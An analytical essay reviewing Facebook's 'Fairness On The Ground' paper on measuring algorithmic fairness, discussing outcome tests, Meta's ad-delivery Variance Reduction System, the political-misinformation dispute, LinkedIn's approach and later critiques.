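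Because the test makes fewer assumptions, it is often inconclusive and doesn't measure the size of the bias. It would be inconclusive for the labelers above, who remove 20% of group A's posts and 12.5% of group B's; 80% and 64% of those removals are correct, respectively. The finding that they held the groups to different standards therefore depends on the bell curves.

### Looking for the cause

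Many researchers who propose a fairness metric also propose an algorithm that forces a model to satisfy it. Bakalar and colleagues think this is often unwise. They argue that such an algorithm makes the model less accurate, so more people suffer from its errors. They also argue that engineers who build the metric into training will never see the gap that would have alerted them to a problem. That problem may be too few features, errors in the inputs, missing data or a badly chosen target.

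The paper's best examples of fixing a cause of bias come from other organizations. IBM used more representative photographs to retrain a system that classified faces by gender, and reportedly cut its error rate for dark-skinned women almost tenfold. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, noticed that their model for detecting toxic comments flagged harmless ones containing words such as "gay" or "muslim". They added neutral sentences with those words to the training data, and the model improved overall. A platform can also coach individual labelers who are too strict or too lenient. If the problem is widespread, the platform should review its guidelines, how it selects labelers and whether they are representative.

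This is sensible advice, but "Fairness On The Ground" overstates the case in saying that automatic fixes *necessarily* reduce performance. They do reduce the score a model is trained to maximize, but if the labels are biased, a model that matches them less closely may be more accurate in reality. Looking for the cause can also take a long time, and the paper doesn't explain what a platform should do about the people it is harming in the meantime.

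### Missing data on race

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Facebook asked users for their age and gender, but internet platforms rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation. Bakalar and colleagues admit that unresolved conflicts between privacy and fairness sometimes left them without the data for an analysis.

Miranda Bogen and Jonathan Tannen, who co-wrote "Fairness On The Ground", later co-wrote *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021), which describes ways of measuring racial differences in the United States that the company was then piloting. One was Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. By January 2023 the company was using a version with added privacy protections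 to measure ad delivery (Meta, 2023). It had also begun asking some Instagram users to state their race in a survey, and it split the encrypted answers among several organizations so that none of them, including Meta, could read an individual's response.

Gaps between groups are harder to see when race is estimated. Suppose the implied thresholds for two groups are 80% and 60%, and near the threshold, a fifth of the posts assigned to each group actually come from the other. If these misassignments are random, the measured thresholds will be 76% and 64%, and the measured gap will shrink from 20 points to 12. "Fairness On The Ground" leaves open what happens when mistakes about group membership are related to mistakes about the posts.

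### Rankings and ad delivery

The paper's method works for yes-or-no decisions by one model or one set of labelers, but much of what Facebook does is different. It ranks posts in a feed, and several models may affect one outcome. Checking each model separately can miss a problem that arises only when they interact. Bakalar and colleagues had no measure to recommend for such systems.

*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) soon offered an outcome test for rankings. If a ranking is unbiased, swapping two neighbors shouldn't systematically improve it. An auditor can therefore check whether women who rank directly above men have better outcomes on average. The researchers tested InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notifies people about jobs, by ranking the top 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs. They counted applying for the job and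 getting a recruiter's attention as good outcomes. At all ten pairs of adjacent positions, when a woman ranked directly above a man, the man did better on average, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. Men also did better than women to whom the algorithm gave the same score. LinkedIn has since retired that version.

The test can miss a small bias because the higher-ranked person may be better by a wide margin. In a real feed, people click on posts partly because they are at the top, so an auditor has to correct for that, ideally with an experiment that shuffles the order. The test also does not assess whether the ranking's goal is a good one, so a feed could pass while promoting posts that make people miserable, as long as people click on them.

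Meta uses several models and an auction to choose which ad to show someone. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will respond, adds a score for the ad's quality and picks a winner. An apartment ad may therefore reach mostly one group even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing-ad algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race, national origin and sex, according to the Justice Department. Meta settled without admitting the allegations. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

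VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio, *E*, starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and is the group's share of all the ad views those people had. The delivery ratio, *D*, is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

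If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but the ad's views split 40% to 60%, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to shift from one gender to the other to match the eligible ratios. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% in 91.7% of ads for gender and 81% for estimated race. When an ad's views differ too much from the eligible ratios, VRS raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular viewers, without receiving any individual's race or gender.

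This fits one principle in "Fairness On The Ground", that a company should change how it uses predictions, not the predictions themselves. Otherwise it differs greatly from the paper's method. The variance is a form of demographic parity, which Bakalar and colleagues rejected for content moderation, and VRS corrects the imbalance automatically without looking for its cause. Parity is easier to defend here, though, because the purpose is to distribute news of opportunities, and showing someone an apartment ad doesn't accuse them of anything.

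Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS from outside by running the same ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad to switch the system on. They adapted the method from a 2019 study that Bogen co-wrote. In all 18 tests by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios. They used the average delivery of their own VRS ads as the target instead, which was bound to make those ads look accurate. Delivery did clearly change, though. The audience for a hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

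Across 36 pairs of ads, VRS reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. Both groups saw the hair-product ad less in four of six comparisons. VRS also had much less effect when the researchers labeled that ad as a job or credit ad, categories that Meta had added voluntarily. With those labels, its audience was 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%.

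Some loss of reach may be avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four equal campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than with one $20 VRS campaign. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them.

The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts total views, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, exempting the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but the official reviewer, Guidehouse, was poorly placed to find out much independently. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent, and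 the firm checked calculations on summary data that Meta supplied. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that VRS doesn't address discrimination by disability or national origin, or against groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women.

It is unclear whether VRS still operates. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. On August 30, Meta was still telling advertisers how to choose a special ad category (archived copy, ConductAtlas 2026). Choosing the housing, employment or credit category used to switch VRS on, but those categories also restrict whom advertisers can target, so Meta could have kept the categories without VRS.

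## Who decides what is fair, and what outside researchers said

Someone has to choose a cost ratio and write the rules before a platform can check whether its models and labelers apply that ratio. Bakalar and colleagues look for unfairness at three levels, so that each problem can be sent to someone able to fix it. At the product level, they ask what a product is for and whose interests it should favor. At the policy level, they ask whether the company's rules reflect its values and suit the people they cover. At the implementation level, they ask how accurately labelers and models carry out those rules. Their bullying example raises questions at all three levels.

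| Level | Questions about the bullying system | Who should fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Should software remove posts before a person has looked at them? How many wrongful removals are acceptable to catch more bullying? | Product leaders, who may have to change the product's goals and move staff and money |
| Policy | What counts as bullying? Does it depend on whether the target belongs to a certain group, and if so, which groups? | The people responsible for policy |
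| Implementation | Do labelers apply the written rules correctly? Do the models make the chosen trade-off for every group? | Engineers for the models, and whoever selects and instructs the labelers |

Bakalar and colleagues explicitly assign only some of these questions, and they treat the trade-off between errors as both a product and a policy question. An engineer can retrain a model that misjudges one group's posts but can't rewrite the harassment policy, and neither an engineer nor a policy writer can change the product's purpose.

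The levels are most useful when a system passes its tests and people still object to it. Narayanan (2025) describes such a case in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* While working as a Facebook moderator, Viana Ferguson saw a photo of a Black child in a white family, captioned "a home is not a home without a pet". She considered the post racist but couldn't persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that arose only from the photo and the caption together. An expert applying the same rules would probably have sided with the manager. If Ferguson had removed the post, a comparison of labelers with experts would then have counted her decision as a false positive. The fault was in the policy, so training labelers would not have fixed it.

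The boundaries between the three levels are less clear when a company chooses what a model should predict. Bakalar and colleagues list a badly chosen target among the causes of unfairness in a model, which would make it a problem of implementation. But a team that builds a feed to predict clicks, rather than what people will later be glad they read, has largely decided what the product is for. If the company treats that choice as a modeling detail, it hides the kind of value judgment the levels are supposed to expose.

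### Fairness as a continuing process

Bakalar and colleagues don't expect a company to settle these questions for good. People in computer science, law and philosophy disagree about what fairness means, and regulations and public expectations change. Products change too, and an analyst may discover, for instance, that earlier fairness fixes have together caused a new harm. New technology can also create a risk before anyone agrees on a remedy.

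"Fairness On The Ground" calls it irresponsible to claim that tools, checklists or frameworks are enough. It says companies should also consult subject experts and people who have experienced the harm in question, and revisit their decisions as circumstances change. It leaves a detailed account of this process to future work, and doesn't explain who chooses the people to consult, what happens when they disagree, or whether anyone can stop a launch. The paper reports that separating the levels made conversations with product teams more constructive, but gives no example. Concentrating on measurement is reasonable in a twelve-page paper, but the measurements only check whether a system follows a decision, and the paper doesn't describe how Facebook made one.

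### The political-misinformation case

Hao's article, which MIT Technology Review published on the day Facebook announced the paper, describes a dispute over what is fair. Joel Kaplan was Facebook's vice president of global public policy and its highest-ranking Republican. After Republicans began accusing the company of anti-conservative bias in 2016, his team started reviewing models that detect misinformation, partly to make sure that they didn't penalize conservatives disproportionately. The team grouped users by some of the roughly 200 traits attached to each profile. Hao reports that these traits, supplied by users or estimated by models, included race and political and religious leanings. This seems to conflict with the statement by Bakalar and colleagues that internet platforms rarely collect or infer race or religion.

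The Responsible AI team later wrote in a case study for the Fairness Flow documentation that if conservatives post a greater share of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, the model should flag a greater share of conservative content, and the same applies to liberals. But members of Kaplan's team demanded that models affect conservatives no more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once blocked a medical-misinformation model that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researchers couldn't release it until they removed the difference in its effect on the two groups, which the former researcher thought made the model pointless.

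The arithmetic supports the researcher. Suppose each side posts 1,000 articles about vaccines, and 100 are false on one side and 40 on the other. A perfect detector would flag 100 articles from the first side and 40 from the second. To flag equal numbers, it would have to make 60 mistakes by missing false articles from the first side, flagging true ones from the second, or both. Kaplan's team was in effect asking for demographic parity, which Bakalar and colleagues reject for content moderation.

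One weakness of the guidance is that it assumes people agree on what is false. "Public consensus" is a poor standard for a new or disputed claim, and a conservative who distrusted the labels would not accept a count based on them. Bringing in experts to check the labelers would only shift the argument to the choice of experts. This problem matters little for most anti-vaccine claims, because the scientific evidence against them is strong, but it would matter for other political topics.

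"Fairness On The Ground" would have an engineer first check whether liberal and conservative posts at the decision threshold were equally likely to be misinformation. If they were, Kaplan's team could still ask for leniency, but it would have to argue openly that wrongly flagging a conservative's post did more harm than wrongly flagging a liberal's, or that missing conservative misinformation did less harm than missing liberal misinformation. That would have been an improvement, but Bakalar and colleagues refer policy problems to "policy stakeholders", who at Facebook might well have included Kaplan's team, without saying who could overrule a bad answer. According to Hao, early members of Quiñonero Candela's lab had hoped it would become a central hub with the power to stop projects that broke its guidelines. In 2021 the company still wasn't enforcing its guidelines on which definition of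 fairness to use.

Hao's account of the blocked model relies on one unnamed former researcher. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behavior. He said the similar cases in other newspapers were individual instances that reporters had mischaracterized, and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, called the article's core narrative incorrect but didn't dispute the reported facts, according to VentureBeat. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, alleged factual errors, but Hao and her editor reviewed his claims and found no errors.

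The magazine corrected a line that suggested Kaplan himself had used Fairness Flow. He had not, although members of his team had invoked fairness to request retraining that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. Many of the incidents in the article also happened before Facebook adopted the tool, so they are evidence about who had the power to define fairness at the company, not about how well the tool or the paper's method worked.

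Facebook had Fairness Flow, but Hao found that none of the teams working directly on the news feed, advertising or other products had to test their models for fairness. She also found that the company still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. In 2020, a civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned called for regular and mandatory testing. In its post of 31 March 2021, Facebook confirmed that using Fairness Flow was optional, though encouraged. The company aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually but gave no date, saying it first needed tools and procedures flexible enough for its many products. That is a good reason not to impose one metric on every team, but Facebook could have required each team to record which test it had used and why.

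### What the critics were judging

Four outside critics commented on Facebook's fairness work in the press that month, but none of their published remarks were about "Fairness On The Ground" itself.

Two of the outside researchers spoke to Hao for her article. One was Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup Parity advised companies on the responsible use of AI. After Hao showed her documentation of the team's work, Chowdhury found it oddly removed from what Facebook builds and was surprised that the team discussed fairness and inclusion but not "the very real issues happening today". Quiñonero Candela told Hao that other teams were responsible for misinformation and extremism, and that his couldn't study everything. Hao confirmed that no team had a mandate to limit misinformation by changing the recommendation systems. Chowdhury's criticism applies only partly to the paper. "Fairness On The Ground"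 covers the questions she wanted the company to ask at its product level, but it discusses that level briefly, and all its formulas and measurements are about implementation.

Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies' effects on human rights, responded to Hao's description of the team's work by asking whether recommending extremist groups would be fair if everyone got the recommendation. The question was practical, because a Facebook researcher had found in 2016 that the company's recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Bakalar and colleagues would agree with Biddle that equal treatment isn't enough, since they write that the rules themselves must be "fair, just and reasonable". They also count harms, so equal harm to everyone would still weigh against a recommendation. But Biddle's broader complaint was that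 companies make up the terms and then follow them, and nothing in the paper prevents that.

The other two critics, Mike Cook and Os Keyes, responded by email to Facebook's Fairness Flow post of 31 March, VentureBeat reported. Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, argued that the tool only confirms that a model's output is consistent with its input, however bad the input is. If mostly men click on ads for technology jobs, he suggested, Facebook's standard might allow it to show those ads mostly to men. This objection is a little harsh on the labeler tests, which Facebook designed to catch some bad input, but it is strong where the label is a click. Bakalar and colleagues think a website can measure clicks perfectly, but click data doesn't explain why fewer women clicked, so under their approach someone at the product level would have to notice the problem.

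Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, called Fairness Flow a standard process and asked where the company's experts came from, since labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might understand accuracy differently. The paper leaves this question open, because its method treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Keyes also doubted whether the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. Bakalar and colleagues go a little further than the post on this point, mentioning comparisons between intersections of groups and admitting that any division into groups loses part of people's experience, but they only work through an example with two groups.

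### Citations in later research

Outside researchers have written little about the paper. Two articles at the 2022 FAccT conference, the main academic meeting on algorithmic fairness, cite it in passing, and neither evaluates its method. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) cite it to support the points that companies face trade-offs between values and that people other than machine-learning practitioners should help resolve them. They go into more detail than Bakalar and colleagues do about how people might discuss these trade-offs. They arrange values in a circle, with compatible ones such as privacy and security side by side and conflicting ones such as privacy and explainability apart. They also match ways of presenting information about a system to the needs of different participants.

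The other article is by three researchers at Twitter. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list "Fairness On The Ground" among papers that assume two groups to keep the theory or presentation simple. Their own work shows what can go wrong with more. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and an auditor checks 50 people from each. Chance alone would typically move a group's measured accuracy about 6 percentage points away from 80%, so the auditor would see a wide spread where none exists. On average, the measured variance between *K* groups is

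$$\text{measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

where *σ*² is the sampling variance of each group's result. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the last term, with a further adjustment when the auditor calculates a margin of error by resampling the data. They tested this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ significantly by race and by age. After the correction, they couldn't rule out that there was no difference.

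This matters for anyone who follows Keyes's suggestion to look at intersecting groups, because many of those groups will be small. An auditor who estimated an implied threshold for each of 40 such groups would also find differences due to chance, and might change a model unnecessarily.

### LinkedIn's division between models and products

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest published comparison. Quiñonero Candela, who co-wrote the Facebook paper, led the work after leaving Facebook. He and his colleagues describe Facebook's approach as a comprehensive framework but note that it concentrates on yes-or-no decisions near a threshold. At LinkedIn, they wanted a rule that also worked for rankings and didn't require engineers to choose between definitions of fairness. They argue that engineers can't be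 expected to know enough about every product to make that choice.

By default, LinkedIn's models must treat everyone equally. When a model distributes something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, its scores must be calibrated for every group. Other models must meet a minimum standard of quality for each group. If a search returns 80 men and 20 women because only 20% of qualified people are women, the model passes. LinkedIn addresses unequal outcomes like this through the product, which can show the recruiter that women are underrepresented and suggest broader search criteria.

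Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tried this on a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a person is viewing. Women formed connections more often than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. The team looked for a cause and tried methods that didn't use gender, but the best narrowed the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Recalibrating the scores by gender closed the gap in offline tests. In a live experiment, the recalibrated model increased activity on recommended profiles by 2%. The team also checked whether greater visibility would expose women to harassment. Women accepted more of the connection requests they received (23.4%, up from 20.3%) and reported slightly fewer of them, but they also answered slightly fewer messages.

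At LinkedIn, a change made for fairness corrected the predictions, and the main product measure improved. This counts against the claim in "Fairness On The Ground" that changing a system's predictions to achieve a fairness goal will inevitably make them less useful to every group. The result fits better with the paper's advice to look for a cause first, though in this case the search didn't lead to a remedy.

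LinkedIn's rule still involves a value judgment, which the company's researchers call a conscious choice. They concede that accurate scores can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the site, a model may rate even a highly qualified member of that group poorly. The researchers suggest using perhaps 5% of sessions to show people the model has too little data on, so that it can learn from the results. They leave the details of LinkedIn's broader equity strategy to future work. Both companies have published far more about testing models than about deciding what they owe the people who use their products.

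### Fairness beyond the model

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks this emphasis on models is mistaken. He argues that a model's statistical properties have little to do with what happens to people, because the results depend on the institution that uses it. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, and a defendant might still have had no effective way to challenge the score. Hiring software can also pass a bias audit without anyone showing that it identifies good employees. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

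The three levels address part of this criticism, since a company that took the product level seriously would ask whether to use such a tool at all. Narayanan's other argument is more serious for the paper because it challenges the order of the steps. Bakalar and colleagues want people to list the drawbacks and benefits, choose a trade-off and then check that the system achieves it. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in advance and instead discover them by choosing between specific policies. A moderator may not know whether a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed insult, but may have a clear opinion after seeing 50 posts that each threshold would remove.

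That is a good reason to let people see the consequences before they commit to a number, but they still need a number, and Narayanan agrees that automated systems need explicit goals. The paper's method could help because it infers a cost ratio from decisions people have already made. Narayanan also praises a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents regarded even short periods in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. Someone setting a cost ratio for bail would need this kind of evidence, and it leads to a far more radical conclusion than equalizing error rates.

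Narayanan disagrees with "Fairness On The Ground" most about who should decide what is fair. Bakalar and colleagues would have a company consult experts and affected people and then decide for itself. Narayanan thinks questions such as how far a company must compensate for historical inequality belong to democratic politics. Consultation can alert a company to harms it has overlooked, but it gives the people consulted no power over the result.

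### Supervision and the team's later fate

Lenders in the United States have much less freedom to decide whether to test their models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial institutions look for discrimination. Bogen also co-wrote the Facebook paper. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for complying with it. These institutions all had a required testing procedure, often with closer checks for models that affect customers directly. Some sorted model inputs into red, yellow and green lists, where red inputs were banned and yellow ones needed further analysis.

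Black and colleagues found that supervision was the main reason for this work. Financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect discrimination, but the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they were discriminated against. A rejected applicant may never learn how a model treated others, so a system based on complaints will miss a lot of discrimination.

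The study provides stronger evidence that supervision leads firms to test for discrimination than that testing reduces it. Testing methods varied widely between firms, and the results often depended on how well a program handled competing business interests and legal uncertainty. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own professional networks. Supervision is also weakening. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unintentional discrimination from its main fair-lending regulation, though courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits such discrimination.

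No US regulator routinely examined Facebook's moderation models in this way, and the Responsible AI team depended on the company's continued support. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI.
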